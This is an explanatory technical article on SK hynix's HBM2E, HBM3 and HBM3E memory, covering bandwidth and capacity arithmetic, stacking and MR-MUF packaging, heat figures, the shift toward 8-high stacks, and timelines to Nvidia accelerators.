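# SK hynix high-bandwidth memory from HBM2E to HBM3E

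## What high-bandwidth memory is and how to read its figures

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of stacked chips that sit right beside a processor and connect to it through a very wide interface. It is mainly used in accelerators, the processors that companies such as Nvidia build for AI work and sell with the memory already in the package. SK hynix, a South Korean chipmaker, developed the first HBM in 2013 and has been Nvidia's leading supplier since the HBM3 generation. Its main rivals are Samsung and Micron. SK hynix began volume production of HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E between 2020 and 2024. These generations share one basic design, and most of the figures that differ between them can be calculated with two short formulas.

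### Why the processor needs memory close by

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and it does only a little arithmetic with each one before it needs the next. Some models use only a share of their weights for each token, but that share is still large. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, call this stage memory bound, meaning that the processor spends its time waiting for data. The processor can handle all the tokens in the user's prompt at once, so arithmetic is more often the limit when reading the prompt.

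SK hynix (2024) calculated that a processor with four HBM3E stacks could read all 70 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3 70B model 35 times per second. The figure is correct if each parameter takes two bytes, because the model then fills 140 GB and 35 readings come to 4.9 TB, the most that four such stacks can deliver in a second. If the processor reads the whole model for every token, a single user gets at most 35 tokens per second, however fast the processor does the arithmetic.

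An operator can get much more out of the same hardware by serving many users in one batch, since each pass over the weights then yields a token for every user. *RoMe* (Nam, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a simpler memory interface, puts the usual batch size in the hundreds of requests. Batching eases the memory problem but doesn't remove it, because the processor must also read each conversation's KV cache, a store of intermediate results that grows as the conversation gets longer.

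Arithmetic has improved faster than memory. According to Ma and Patterson, the speed of Nvidia's processors at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Ordinary server memory is too slow to close this gap. A 64 GB module of DDR5, the current standard type, delivers about 51 GB per second, so it would take 16 modules to match one HBM3 stack. Memory on the processor chip itself is fast but small. Cerebras and Groq, two companies that filled whole chips with it, later had to add external memory because language models had become too large to fit. HBM is faster than server memory and holds more than on-chip memory, but it has become more expensive. Ma and Patterson found that a gigabyte of HBM cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, while the older DDR4 became cheaper.

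### The parts of a stack

The base die, at the bottom of a stack, is a chip that manages the traffic between the stack and the processor. The DRAM dies above it are thin memory chips that hold the data. An "8-high" stack has eight of them and a "12-high" stack has twelve (SK hynix writes "8-layer" and "12-layer"). Through-silicon vias (TSVs) connect the dies vertically. They are conductors that pass through thousands of fine holes in each die, and they carry data, commands and current, according to SK hynix (2020). According to *DL-PIM* (2025), the TSVs take up the central area of the base die, next to the circuits that face the processor and a section for testing. SK hynix bonds the dies together with melted solder and a liquid that hardens.

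The finished stack and the processor sit side by side on a silicon interposer, a slab of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board can have. Engineers call this a 2.5D package because the memory is stacked vertically but the processor sits beside it.

Nam and colleagues trace the path of data that the processor requests from memory. Each DRAM die contains many banks, which are grids of memory cells. A bank fetches 256 bits (32 bytes) and passes them to a buffer it shares with neighbouring banks. Wiring inside the die carries the bits to the TSVs, which carry them down to the base die. From there they cross the interposer to the processor's memory controller, the circuit that schedules requests.

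High-bandwidth memory gets its bandwidth by transferring data over many wires at once. Every stack from HBM2E to HBM3E has 1,024 data connections, which the industry calls pins or I/Os. Graphics memory uses fewer, faster connections. According to *JEDEC Updates HBM2 Memory Standard To 3.2 Gbps* (Smith, 2020), a graphics card with 256 connections running at 14 gigabits per second each gets 448 GB per second from all its memory chips together, while a single HBM2 stack gets 410 GB per second with each connection running at less than a quarter of that speed. Using many slower connections also saves power. SK hynix says its first HBM had more than four times the speed of the fastest graphics memory of the time and used 40% less power.

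A taller stack holds more data but is no faster, because twelve dies share the same 1,024 connections as eight. Each die connects to only some of them, as *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) explains. In the layout SK hynix presented at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, four dies form a group, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). An 8-high stack therefore has two groups and a 12-high stack has three, and the controller selects which group to access over the shared connections.

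### Bandwidth and capacity

The bandwidth of a stack follows from its pin rate, the number of gigabits that each data connection carries per second:

**bandwidth (GB/s) = pin rate (Gb/s) × 1,024 ÷ 8**

The division by 8 converts bits to bytes. At 3.6 Gb/s, HBM2E's 1,024 connections carry 3,686.4 gigabits per second, or 460.8 GB per second. Since 1,024 ÷ 8 is 128, multiplying the pin rate by 128 is quicker. HBM3 at 6.4 Gb/s therefore provides 819.2 GB per second. SK hynix has quoted two top speeds for HBM3E. The first, 9.2 Gb/s, gives 1,177.6 GB per second, and the second, 9.6 Gb/s for the 12-high version, gives 1,228.8 GB per second. Press reports often round the first bandwidth to 1.18 TB/s and write its pin rate as 9.2 GT/s (gigatransfers per second), which is equivalent here to 9.2 Gb/s.

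Capacity is simpler still:

**capacity (GB) = density of one die (Gb) ÷ 8 × number of dies**

Makers give the density of a die in gigabits (Gb) and the capacity of a stack in gigabytes (GB), which are easy to confuse. A 16 Gb die holds 2 GB, so a stack of eight holds 16 GB and a stack of twelve holds 24 GB. A 24 Gb die holds 3 GB, so the same stacks hold 24 GB and 36 GB. *Potential Applications of HBF in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) notes that adding capacity requires either denser dies or more of them, and that both make the stack harder to build.

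| SK hynix product | Die density | Capacity | Top pin rate | Bandwidth | Full readings per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E, 8-high | 16 Gb | 16 GB | 3.6 Gb/s | 461 GB/s | 29 |
| HBM3, 8-high | 16 Gb | 16 GB | 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s | 51 |
| HBM3, 12-high | 16 Gb | 24 GB | 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s | 34 |
| HBM3E, 8-high | 24 Gb | 24 GB | 9.2 Gb/s | 1,178 GB/s | 49 |
| HBM3E, 12-high | 24 Gb | 36 GB | 9.6 Gb/s | 1,229 GB/s | 34 |

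The last column is bandwidth divided by capacity: how often the processor could read everything in a full stack within one second.

The first HBM3 was 78% faster than HBM2E but had the same capacity. SK hynix had kept the 16 Gb die, so AMD and Nvidia would have to buy the 12-high version if they wanted more memory per stack, as Smith (2021) pointed out in *SK Hynix Announces Its First HBM3 Memory*. The 12-high version, which SK hynix (2023) later sent to customers as samples, had 50% more capacity and the same bandwidth. HBM3E then reached 24 GB with only eight dies, because each die was denser, and had 44% more bandwidth than HBM3. "24 GB" on a data sheet can therefore refer to either 12-high HBM3 or 8-high HBM3E. The 12-high HBM3E has 50% more capacity than the 8-high version but only 4% more bandwidth, all of it from a higher pin rate.

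The number of times a stack can be read in full each second matters because a language model reads its weights from memory to generate each token. For both 12-high products, that number is 34. If an operator moves from a 24 GB HBM3 stack filled with weights to a 36 GB HBM3E stack and fills that too, the new model is 50% larger, but a single user waits just as long for each token. If the operator keeps the old model on the new stack, token generation speeds up by the full increase in bandwidth. Whether capacity or bandwidth matters more to a buyer depends on whether they want a larger model or faster output.

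### Names, standards and channels

The names HBM2 and HBM3, without the E, come from JEDEC, the microelectronics standards body, which has more than 300 member companies. Memory makers and their customers write its standards together. When JEDEC published HBM3 as JESD238 in January 2022, the chair of its HBM subcommittee was a marketing director at Nvidia. SK hynix was designing its HBM3 while the standard was still under negotiation. In the company's *First Movers on a Path That No-one Has Taken Before* (2022), an SK hynix engineer recalled that the company at one point could not build what it had agreed to and had to persuade JEDEC to change the specification.

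The "E" stands for an extended version and began as the makers' own label. JEDEC raised the top speed of HBM2 to 3.2 Gb/s in early 2020. Smith noted at the time that JEDEC still called the memory HBM2, although Samsung and SK hynix were already calling it HBM2E. HBM3E, which SK hynix describes as the extended version of HBM3, has a similar history. Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix Samples 9 GT/s HBM3E* remarked in August 2023 that the makers were preparing to mass-produce it before JEDEC had formally published a standard for it. JEDEC's April 2025 revision is still titled *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM3) DRAM*. SK hynix counts the extended versions as full generations, so in its announcements HBM3 is the fourth generation and HBM3E the fifth.

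A new number in the name, as in HBM3, marks a bigger change than an added E, as in HBM2E. SK hynix's planners said that making HBM2E any faster under the HBM2 specification would have required a larger product or higher power consumption. The HBM3 standard lowered the operating voltage from 1.2 to 1.1 volts, required each die to correct errors in its own data, and divided the connections differently.

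High-bandwidth memory divides its data connections into groups called channels. Each channel has its own commands and memory cells, so it can work without waiting for another. HBM2E has eight channels of 128 connections, and HBM3 has sixteen of 64. Both have 1,024 connections in total, so doubling the number of channels does not by itself add bandwidth.

HBM3 has narrower channels because memory banks have not sped up as much as the connections. Nam and colleagues explain that DRAM cells have hardly become faster over the years, and that a bank still delivers its 32 bytes at much the same pace as before. Graphics processors also work best with pieces of about that size. If the connections of a 128-bit channel ran almost twice as fast, the banks could fill it only by sending larger pieces, and the processor would often discard part of each piece. Narrower channels avoid this by keeping the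 demand on each channel's banks about the same. At top speed, an HBM2E channel carries 57.6 GB per second and an HBM3 channel carries 51.2, but HBM3 has twice as many channels.

*What Designers Need to Know About HBM3* (Murdock, 2022) describes a single memory access. Each channel splits into two halves, called pseudo-channels. In HBM2E, a pseudo-channel is 8 bytes wide and sends data four times in a row; in HBM3, it is 4 bytes wide and sends data eight times. Each access therefore delivers 32 bytes in both generations. HBM3E keeps HBM3's arrangement. HBM4 doubles the number of connections to 2,048, so the shortcut of multiplying by 128 gives half its true bandwidth.

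### Rated speeds and lower listed speeds

All the pin rates in the table are maxima that SK hynix announced. Smith warned in 2021 that memory companies like to quote laboratory speeds above what the standard defines. His example was SK hynix's HBM2E, which the company advertised at 3.6 Gb/s when the official limit was 3.2 Gb/s. A few months later, Murdock gave 3.6 Gb/s as the limit in the newer revision of the standard. Micron states in a footnote that the pin speed of its HBM3E is an estimate from tests in its factory. Memory may run slower in a real accelerator, because the memory controller also has to keep up and the accelerator's designer may choose a lower speed.

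SK hynix itself has published lower figures. ServeTheHome's report of the Hot Chips talk lists 460 GB per second for HBM2E, 717 for HBM3 and 1,024 for HBM3E. Dividing the last two by 128 gives pin rates of 5.6 and 8 Gb/s, whereas the company announced 6.4 and up to 9.6. ServeTheHome gives no explanation for the difference. The HBM3E figure matches the first one SK hynix published, in May 2023, when AnandTech's *SK Hynix Publishes First Info on HBM3E Memory* reported 8 Gb/s and 1 TB per second. By August of that year the company was quoting 1.15 TB per second. It later quoted 1.18 TB per second and finally, for the 12-high version, 9.6 Gb/s, which is 20% faster than the first HBM3E pin rate.

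The speedup between generations depends considerably on which figures are used. With the Hot Chips figures, HBM3 was 56% faster than HBM2E instead of 78%, and HBM3E was 2.2 times as fast as HBM2E instead of 2.7 times. Industry-wide tables give figures that are too high for SK hynix. Ma and Patterson list HBM3E at up to 9.8 Gb/s and 16 dies, which are maximums for the whole industry and higher than the figures for either SK hynix product in the table.

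Even an accurate pin rate gives only the peak bandwidth, which assumes that all 1,024 connections are always busy. A bank must open a row of cells before reading it and close the row afterwards, and the controller hides these delays by keeping many banks working at once. Language models suit the memory well in this respect because they mostly read long, unbroken blocks. For an accelerator already on sale, calculating the pin rate from its total memory bandwidth is safer than relying on the memory maker's announcement. Dividing that bandwidth by the number of stacks and then by 128 gives the pin rate at which the accelerator's maker rates the memory.

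## Fitting 12 memory chips into the height of eight

A 12-high stack has to fit into the same height as an 8-high one. Up to HBM3E, the limit was 720 micrometres, including the base die. Jaesik Lee, a packaging executive at SK hynix's American arm, explained the limit at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). One cooling plate sits on top of both the processor and the memory. Processors come from wafers 775 micrometres thick, so a taller stack would stick up beside the processor. To add dies, a memory maker has to thin them and put them closer together, and both make the stack harder to build.

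### From wafer to finished stack

SK hynix first makes the TSVs by etching narrow holes into a wafer, a silicon disc that carries hundreds of DRAM dies, and filling the holes with copper. According to ServeTheHome, the company's main concerns at this stage are uneven processing, copper contamination and low yield (yield is the share of parts that are usable).

The next step is to add microbumps, the tiny metal contacts that solder will join to the next die. A finished stack has hundreds of thousands of them. Both the bumps and the copper in the holes are electroplated. Applied Materials, which sells plating machines, stresses in *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* that the plating has to be even so that the holes fill properly and the bumps are all the same height. A bump that is too short may not touch the die it should connect to.

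SK hynix then grinds down the back of the wafer. Too much grinding can hurt a die's performance and make it more vulnerable to shocks, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Thin silicon also bends, and this bending, called warpage, causes problems in most of the later steps.

Lee, Park and colleagues at SK hynix described those steps for an 8-high HBM3 stack in *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack* (2023). When stacking starts, the base dies are still joined in one wafer. A machine dips each DRAM die in flux, which cleans the metal so that solder will stick, and sets the die in place. When all eight levels are in position, heat melts the solder in every joint at once.

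If a die is warped, some of its bumps don't touch the die below and the solder doesn't join. The team looked for these bad joints under optical and electron microscopes. Most were at the bottom of the stack, where the first die meets the base wafer, or at the top, where the last die is thicker than the others. All the joints formed properly as long as the dies' warpage stayed within 20 micrometres in either direction.

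Changing the order of stacking raised that limit to 30 micrometres. At first the machine finished each stack before starting the next, which put neighbouring dies from a wafer in the same stack. Neighbouring dies tend to bend the same way, so their bends added up. Laying one level across the whole wafer before starting another mixed the dies in each stack, so their bends partly cancelled out.

The joined dies have gaps of 15 micrometres between them, which SK hynix fills with a liquid epoxy compound that hardens. The usual fault is a void, a pocket of trapped air. With the wafer facing up, Lee and colleagues found voids about 200 micrometres across in the middle of most dies. Turning the wafer face down helped, but some voids remained near the wafer's centre, where the machine had dispensed the compound. The team removed these by dispensing the compound in lines over the centre of each die.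 They located voids with acoustic microscopy, which does no damage, and ground some samples open to check. The compound can also warp the whole wafer because it shrinks more than silicon as it cools, so they compared three resins and chose the one that bent the wafer least.

Lee and colleagues then mounted finished stacks on an interposer for reliability tests. The stacks survived 1,000 cycles between −55 and 125°C, 1,008 hours at 150°C, and long periods in hot, humid air.

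In production, SK hynix tests each stack before it goes into a package with a processor, because a defective stack would waste costly interposer space. ServeTheHome adds that memory used to go into a system last, whereas HBM goes in first and must withstand the rest of the assembly.

Taller stacks have more chances to fail. If, hypothetically, each die were added successfully 99% of the time, 92% of 8-high stacks would be good but only 89% of 12-high ones. A failure in a 12-high stack can also waste eleven good dies.

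### Why SK hynix changed its method

Mass reflow molded underfill (MR-MUF) melts all the solder at once and then fills the gaps. The rival method, thermal compression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF), puts a film between the dies and presses each die down with heat, so the film melts and glues the dies together.

SK hynix itself used TC-NCF up to HBM2. According to Lee and colleagues, the pressing limits how many bumps a die can have, because the film has to flow between the bumps and too much force can crack the die. MR-MUF doesn't press the dies during stacking, so they can have more bumps. Many of the extra bumps are dummies, which carry no signals and are there only to conduct heat. SK hynix says that MR-MUF allows up to four times as many dummy bumps as TC-NCF, that its compound conducts heat better than the film, and that joining all the dies at once is more efficient.

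The company has given two accounts of how it came to adopt MR-MUF for HBM2E. An SK hynix engineer called the move a calculated risk, taken while other companies stayed with TC-NCF. Gyujei Lee, the head of packaging development and a co-author of the 2023 study, told SK hynix's newsroom that the company had developed a different packaging method after the first HBM, expecting it to be more stable and easier to carry out. That method, which Lee did not name, ran into reliability problems early on. MR-MUF was already in development for later use, so managers hurriedly reviewed the data and simulations and persuaded the company's leadership and customers to accept it for HBM2E. Both accounts can be true, but the second makes the choice look much less planned.

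The best evidence that MR-MUF runs cooler is a direct comparison by Lee and colleagues. They ran two 8-high stacks under the same conditions, one built with each method, and the DRAM in the MR-MUF stack was 14°C cooler. The test ran at only 2.0 Gb/s per pin, less than a third of HBM3's top speed, so the temperature gap in a working accelerator could be quite different. Lee and colleagues also have an interest in the result because they work for SK hynix, which sells the MR-MUF stack.

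ServeTheHome's live report of the 2026 Hot Chips talk gives the opposite comparison. It credits TC-NCF with lower thermal resistivity and high productivity but calls it sensitive to warpage, and it describes MR-MUF as better with warped thin dies but worse with heat. The report, which includes a request to excuse typos, most likely swapped the two methods. With the names switched, its points about heat, productivity and warpage all agree with what SK hynix had published before. They also agree with Tom's Hardware's account of the same talk, in which Jaesik Lee named warpage and the filling of narrow gaps as the main difficulties in building 16-high stacks with MR-MUF.

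### Twelve thinner dies

SK hynix first had to fit 12 dies into the height of eight for the 24 GB HBM3 it announced in April 2023. According to SK hynix, the dies in this stack were 40% thinner than those in the 8-high version, and the gaps between them were 13% narrower.

A rough calculation shows why the dies had to become so much thinner. In the 8-high stack that Lee and colleagues described, eight gaps of 15 micrometres take up 120 of the 720 micrometres. The eight DRAM dies and the base die share the other 600, about 67 each. In a 12-high stack, the twelve gaps are only about 13 micrometres each, but together they take up 156. That leaves 564 micrometres for thirteen dies, or about 43 each, which is 35% less than in the 8-high stack. The narrower gaps still take up more height in total, but they leave more room for the dies than twelve 15-micrometre gaps would.

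A plate's stiffness falls with the cube of its thickness, so a die that is 40% thinner is only about a fifth as stiff. The original MR-MUF could not easily cope with dies that bent so readily. SK hynix made three changes and called the result Advanced MR-MUF:

- New technology controls the thinning of the wafers so that they don't bend.
- A brief burst of intense heat hits each die as the machine stacks it. The bumps under the die fuse to thin pads on the die below, which hold it flat.
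- A new compound fills the narrower gaps under vacuum, with 70 tons of pressure.

The second change departs slightly from the original idea, because the dies no longer sit loose until one final melting. The third adds pressure to a process whose advantage was that it did not press on the dies. However, the pressure comes after stacking, when the dies are already in place, and a liquid spreads it around them.

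SK hynix finished developing the 12-high HBM3 about ten months after starting volume production of the 8-high version. A test engineer on the team said yield and quality were hard to secure early on. Other engineers tested the bumps one by one to find the best bonding conditions, and the team needed many attempts to settle on a way to test the finished product.

The 12-high HBM3E, which went into volume production in September 2024, also uses Advanced MR-MUF. By then a rumour was circulating in the industry that the method was hard to apply to tall stacks. Gyujei Lee said that SK hynix had set out to convince its customers otherwise and regained their trust.

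### What the heat figures compare

SK hynix has published several figures for how much better its newer memory gets rid of heat. They measure different things, so they can't be multiplied together or ranked.

| Improvement | What improved | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 14°C cooler | 8-high stack built with MR-MUF | 8-high stack built with TC-NCF |
| 36% | HBM2E | HBM2 |
| 2.5 times | Advanced MR-MUF | Original MR-MUF |
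| 1.6 times | Compound used in Advanced MR-MUF | Compound used in original MR-MUF |
| 10% | HBM3E | 8-high HBM3 |

The last three rows concern the step from MR-MUF to Advanced MR-MUF, yet they range from 10% to 2.5 times. The 1.6 times figure is for the compound alone. Heat leaving a stack must also pass through silicon, bumps and layers of oxide, so a better compound improves the whole stack by much less. A packaging engineer gave the 2.5 times figure in an interview without explaining how the company had measured it. The 10% figure is the most useful for choosing between products because it compares one product with another.

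Heat becomes harder to remove as dies get thinner. According to Tom's Hardware, a larger share of a thin die is oxide, which conducts heat less well than silicon. Faster pins also concentrate more power in the same area. Some of the gains from better packaging therefore only offset problems that the newer designs create.

### New circuits in the same package

HBM3E also needed circuit changes so that SK hynix could fit the denser 24 Gb dies into a package of the same size. TSVs made this harder because they take up room among the peripheral circuits, which select and control the memory cells and typically fill 20 to 30% of a memory chip.

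The company's engineers presented their solution at ISSCC, a chip design conference. *A 48GB 16-High 1280GB/s HBM3E DRAM with All-Around Power TSV* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes a combination of two changes, one of which was to place the TSVs that carry power all around the die. The extra current paths help keep the voltage steady, which matters more as a stack gets taller and faster.

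The other change concerns the read strobe, a timing signal that tells the base die when to pick up the data arriving from the dies above. SK hynix's *Innovative Design Scheme Helps HBM3E Reach New Heights* (2024) explains that when the processor reads from one group of dies and then from another, the two sets of data can collide if they arrive too close together. At higher speeds there is less time to keep them apart. HBM3 used a strobe with four phases, or staggered timing signals, and needed several sets of TSVs to carry them. HBM3E uses six phases, which leaves more time between signals and halves the number of TSVs the strobe needs.

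With fewer TSVs, the peripheral circuits in the base die became 31% shorter, measured across the surface of the die rather than up the stack. SK hynix says this helped fit the denser memory into the old package size, and that the wider timing margin helped raise the speed. These gains required a more complicated design. Youngjun Ku, an SK hynix engineer, said that better transistors would have been the obvious remedy, but that those seemed to have reached their limit.

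The unchanged package helped accelerator designers. HBM3E also keeps HBM3's connections and channels, so a company with an HBM3 accelerator could put the new stacks in the same places without laying out the accelerator's package again. It still needed a memory controller fast enough to use the extra speed. HBM4 requires a new layout because it has twice as many connections and a larger footprint.

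### The 16-high version

The stack in the ISSCC paper had sixteen DRAM dies and a bandwidth of 1,280 GB per second, or 10 Gb/s per pin. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, announced a 48 GB 16-high HBM3E in November 2024 and promised samples for early 2025. Kwak expected the market for 16-high memory to open only with HBM4, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Introduces World’s First 16-High HBM3E, Providing Samples in Early 2025* (2024). SK hynix was building the HBM3E version to make sure the technology was stable.

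Kwak also said that the 16-high version improved AI training by 18% and inference (running trained models) by 32% compared with 12-high. TrendForce didn't specify which models or systems these figures apply to. Extra dies add no bandwidth, so most of the gain presumably came from fitting more data into memory.

ServeTheHome reports that SK hynix had to roughly halve the die thickness, the gaps and the bump spacing to stay within the height limit. For the dies, this is plausible only if the comparison is with an 8-high stack. If the gaps were half as wide as in the 12-high version, the same calculation as before gives an average of 36 micrometres per die, compared with 43 for 12-high and 67 for 8-high.

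There is no sign that the 16-high HBM3E ever sold in volume. TrendForce's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) says that SK hynix already uses Advanced MR-MUF to build it, but that doesn't show that anyone buys it. Financial News (2026) reported in August 2026 that even in the next generation, HBM4, the 12-high version was in volume production while the 16-high version had only reached qualification, the testing that customers do before they buy.

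It seems to have been a useful trial. TrendForce's *SK hynix May Stick With MR-MUF for HBM4 16-High* (January 2026) reported that the company had considered bonding without flux for its 16-high HBM4 but had decided to keep Advanced MR-MUF. The likely successor is hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without bumps, so the dies can sit closer together. SK hynix doesn't expect to use it before HBM5.

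### Eight dies or twelve

*Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) reports that in 2026 Nvidia began asking Samsung and SK hynix to supply a larger share of 8-high HBM4 for its Vera Rubin accelerators, although taller stacks were available. The reasons given were heat, packaging yield and the shortage of memory.

Nvidia was also reconsidering its plan to use 12-high stacks of HBM4E in Rubin Ultra, an accelerator due in the second half of 2027. Citing The Information, Kwon (2026) reported in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* that by August Nvidia was testing samples with 8-high stacks or with ordinary HBM4. Some had 192 or 256 GB of memory, less than the 288 GB of the current Vera Rubin. Nvidia feared a shortage of HBM4E, and the yield of the 12-high version was uncertain. A month later, Wang (2026) gave cost as another reason in *Nvidia reportedly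 shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*. Samsung and SK hynix were aiming to start volume shipments of 8-high HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*.

SK hynix told investors in October 2026 that the move to shorter stacks resulted from strong demand. Kwon (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배* that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply. These customers wanted to build as many accelerators as possible from limited memory, and shorter stacks gave them more stacks for the same number of gigabytes.

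Twenty-four DRAM dies make two 12-high stacks or three 8-high ones. A stack's bandwidth doesn't depend on its height, so the three shorter stacks have 50% more total bandwidth. A company that needs eight stacks per accelerator can therefore equip 50% more accelerators with the same number of dies if it uses 8-high stacks. Each accelerator has the same bandwidth as one with 12-high stacks, but a third less memory. This suits customers unless their models no longer fit and have to be spread over more accelerators.

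SK hynix has an obvious interest in blaming high demand, and it doesn't mention the heat and yield problems in the other reports. The reasons are compatible, though, since a shorter stack is also cooler and easier to build. The company added that denser dies would make up for much of the lost capacity, but according to Dong (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, it was comparing 12-high HBM4 with 8-high HBM4E. A customer who switches to 8-high HBM4 with the same dies still loses the full third of capacity.

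Shorter stacks also make more work for SK hynix. It takes three 8-high stacks to provide the same amount of memory as two 12-high stacks, which means one more base die and one more stack to package and test. The company said it had already allowed for this in its production plans.

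## From development to shipped accelerators, 2019 to 2026

SK hynix announced HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E at least twice each, once when it had developed the memory and again when it began volume production. No accelerator with the new memory was on sale at either date. The first ones usually went on sale months later, and the wait depended as much on Nvidia's schedule as on the memory.

### What the milestones mean

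Memory is "developed" when its maker decides that the design works. Because the maker alone chooses the date, this is the least informative milestone for a buyer. In October 2021, SK hynix (2021) announced that it had developed HBM3 and would sell it in 16 GB and 24 GB versions. Its engineers had already ground down chips for the 24 GB stack. Yet the company announced a newly developed 24 GB HBM3 in April 2023, and customers were only then testing samples.

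When SK hynix announced HBM3E in August 2023, a customer was already evaluating samples, which are stacks the maker sends out for testing (SK hynix, 2023). The company didn't name the customer, but *SK Hynix provides samples of best-performing HBM3E chip to Nvidia* (Hwang, 2023) identified it as Nvidia.

A memory product is qualified with a customer once that customer has finished its own tests and is willing to buy in volume. According to a TrendForce analysis that TweakTown reported, Samsung's HBM3 entered Nvidia's supply chain in small amounts in late 2023, and AMD certified it for the MI300 accelerators by the first quarter of 2024. SK hynix gave no exact qualification date for its own HBM3, but it said in June 2022 that Nvidia had recently finished evaluating the samples' performance.

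SK hynix (2024) announced volume production of HBM3E in March 2024 and promised deliveries from later that month. TrendForce estimated that more than six months pass between starting a wafer and having the final product, partly because packaging the memory with the processor is a bottleneck. SK hynix must therefore have started the wafers for those deliveries months earlier, quite possibly while Nvidia was still testing samples.

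The last milestone, shipping an accelerator with the memory inside, happens in stages. NVIDIA (2022) announced in September 2022 that the H100 was in "full production", although the first products were not due until October. In March 2023 NVIDIA said that the DGX H100, its own server built around the chip, was also in "full production", although it was still "coming soon" to customers.

### The dates and the gaps between them

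| SK hynix memory | Developed | Volume production | Nvidia accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 12 August 2019 | 2 July 2020 (325 days later) | A100 80GB: shipped October 2020 (3 to 4 months later) |
| HBM3 | 20 October 2021 | 9 June 2022 (232 days later) | H100 with HBM3: planned for late 2022 (5 to 7 months later) |
| HBM3E, 8-high | 21 August 2023 | 19 March 2024 (211 days later) | H200: planned for April to June 2024 (up to 3 months later); B200: in a server by 5 March 2025 (within 12 months) |
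| HBM3E, 12-high | – | 26 September 2024 | Blackwell Ultra: planned for July to December 2025 (9 to 15 months later) |

The "planned" entries are schedules from before the launch, so the real gaps may have been longer.

SK hynix moved from development to production faster with each new version of HBM, though it slightly understated the gaps in its announcements. SK hynix (2020) gave "ten months" for HBM2E, but the gap was nearly eleven, and the "seven months" the company gave for HBM3 was closer to eight. Some of the speedup may also come from the choice of dates, because a company that waits longer before calling a product developed will seem to bring it into production faster. The customer influences the production date too, since SK hynix said it would expand its HBM3 output in line with Nvidia's schedule.

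The gap between production and the accelerator is more useful to a buyer because it shows which side was late.

### When the processor waited for the memory

Nvidia launched the A100 in May 2020 with 40 GB of the older HBM2 and announced an 80 GB version with HBM2E on 16 November. AIwire's *Nvidia Unveils Its A100 80GB GPU Powerhouse Supercomputing Chip* (2020) reported that Nvidia had already shipped several SuperPODs, clusters of at least 20 servers, with the new accelerator in October. NVIDIA (2020) expected other server makers to offer the 80 GB version in the first half of 2021.

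The memory probably delayed the A100's upgrade to 80 GB. Smith (2020), in *NVIDIA Announces A100 80GB*, attributed the improvement to manufacturing, since HBM2E had only entered mass production that year. The Next Platform suspected that the original A100 would have had 80 GB if not for delays.

SK hynix supplied some of the A100's HBM2E, but its share is unclear. The company named no customers in July 2020, and The Next Platform assumed, without giving evidence, that the memory was Samsung's. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found SK hynix memory in a GA100, the processor in the A100, and describes a die from it in *SK Hynix H5WE16ECM 16Gb D1y HBM2E Die Memory Floorplan Analysis*. A single processor isn't enough to establish how much of the memory SK hynix supplied.

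### When the memory waited for the processor

SK hynix began volume production of HBM3 in June 2022, this time before the accelerators that used it had shipped. It expected Nvidia's systems to ship from the third quarter, but Nvidia missed that date. Smith (2022), in *NVIDIA*, reported in September that the first H100 systems would ship in October and would use the PCIe version, a card that plugs into an ordinary server.

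The PCIe version of the H100 used HBM2E. Only the faster SXM version, which needs a special circuit board, used HBM3. Nvidia's partners were to ship the SXM version later in the year, and Nvidia's own DGX servers were to follow in the first quarter of 2023. The first H100s to reach customers therefore contained no HBM3, so dating HBM3 by the H100's launch places it too early.

Nvidia told reporters that components had not caused the delay and that the SXM systems were more complex to finish, but it gave no detailed explanation. Smith pointed out that the DGX also depended on a repeatedly delayed Intel processor. None of this suggests a shortage of HBM3, and SK hynix had started production months before. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* later confirmed the supplier in one case. It found six SK hynix HBM3 stacks around the processor in a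 Grace Hopper Superchip, which combines a Hopper processor like the H100's with an Nvidia CPU.

The 8-high HBM3E arrived closer to schedule for both companies. Choi (2024), in *SK Hynix mass-produces HBM3E chip to supply Nvidia*, expected it to go into an Nvidia processor due in the second quarter of 2024, presumably the H200. For the next generation, Blackwell, TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (5 March 2025) describes a B200, taken from a Supermicro server, that has eight SK hynix HBM3E stacks. In April, TechInsights (2025) added that each stack had eight DRAM dies.

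SK hynix started producing 12-high HBM3E in September 2024 for shipment by the end of the year. It named no customers, but Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix preps for Nvidia Blackwell Ultra and AMD Instinct MI325X* linked the memory to accelerators from Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the Blackwell Ultra chip, the B300, would be available in the second half of 2025, according to TechInsights' *Blackwell Ultra Emphasizes AI Inference*. The gap of nine to fifteen months between the start of memory production and the B300's expected availability is the longest in the table. It probably overstates how long the memory went unused, because packaging takes time and AMD was a possible earlier buyer.

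### Who was first

SK hynix has claimed to be the first to mass-produce HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E. Only the HBM3 claim is free of serious dispute.

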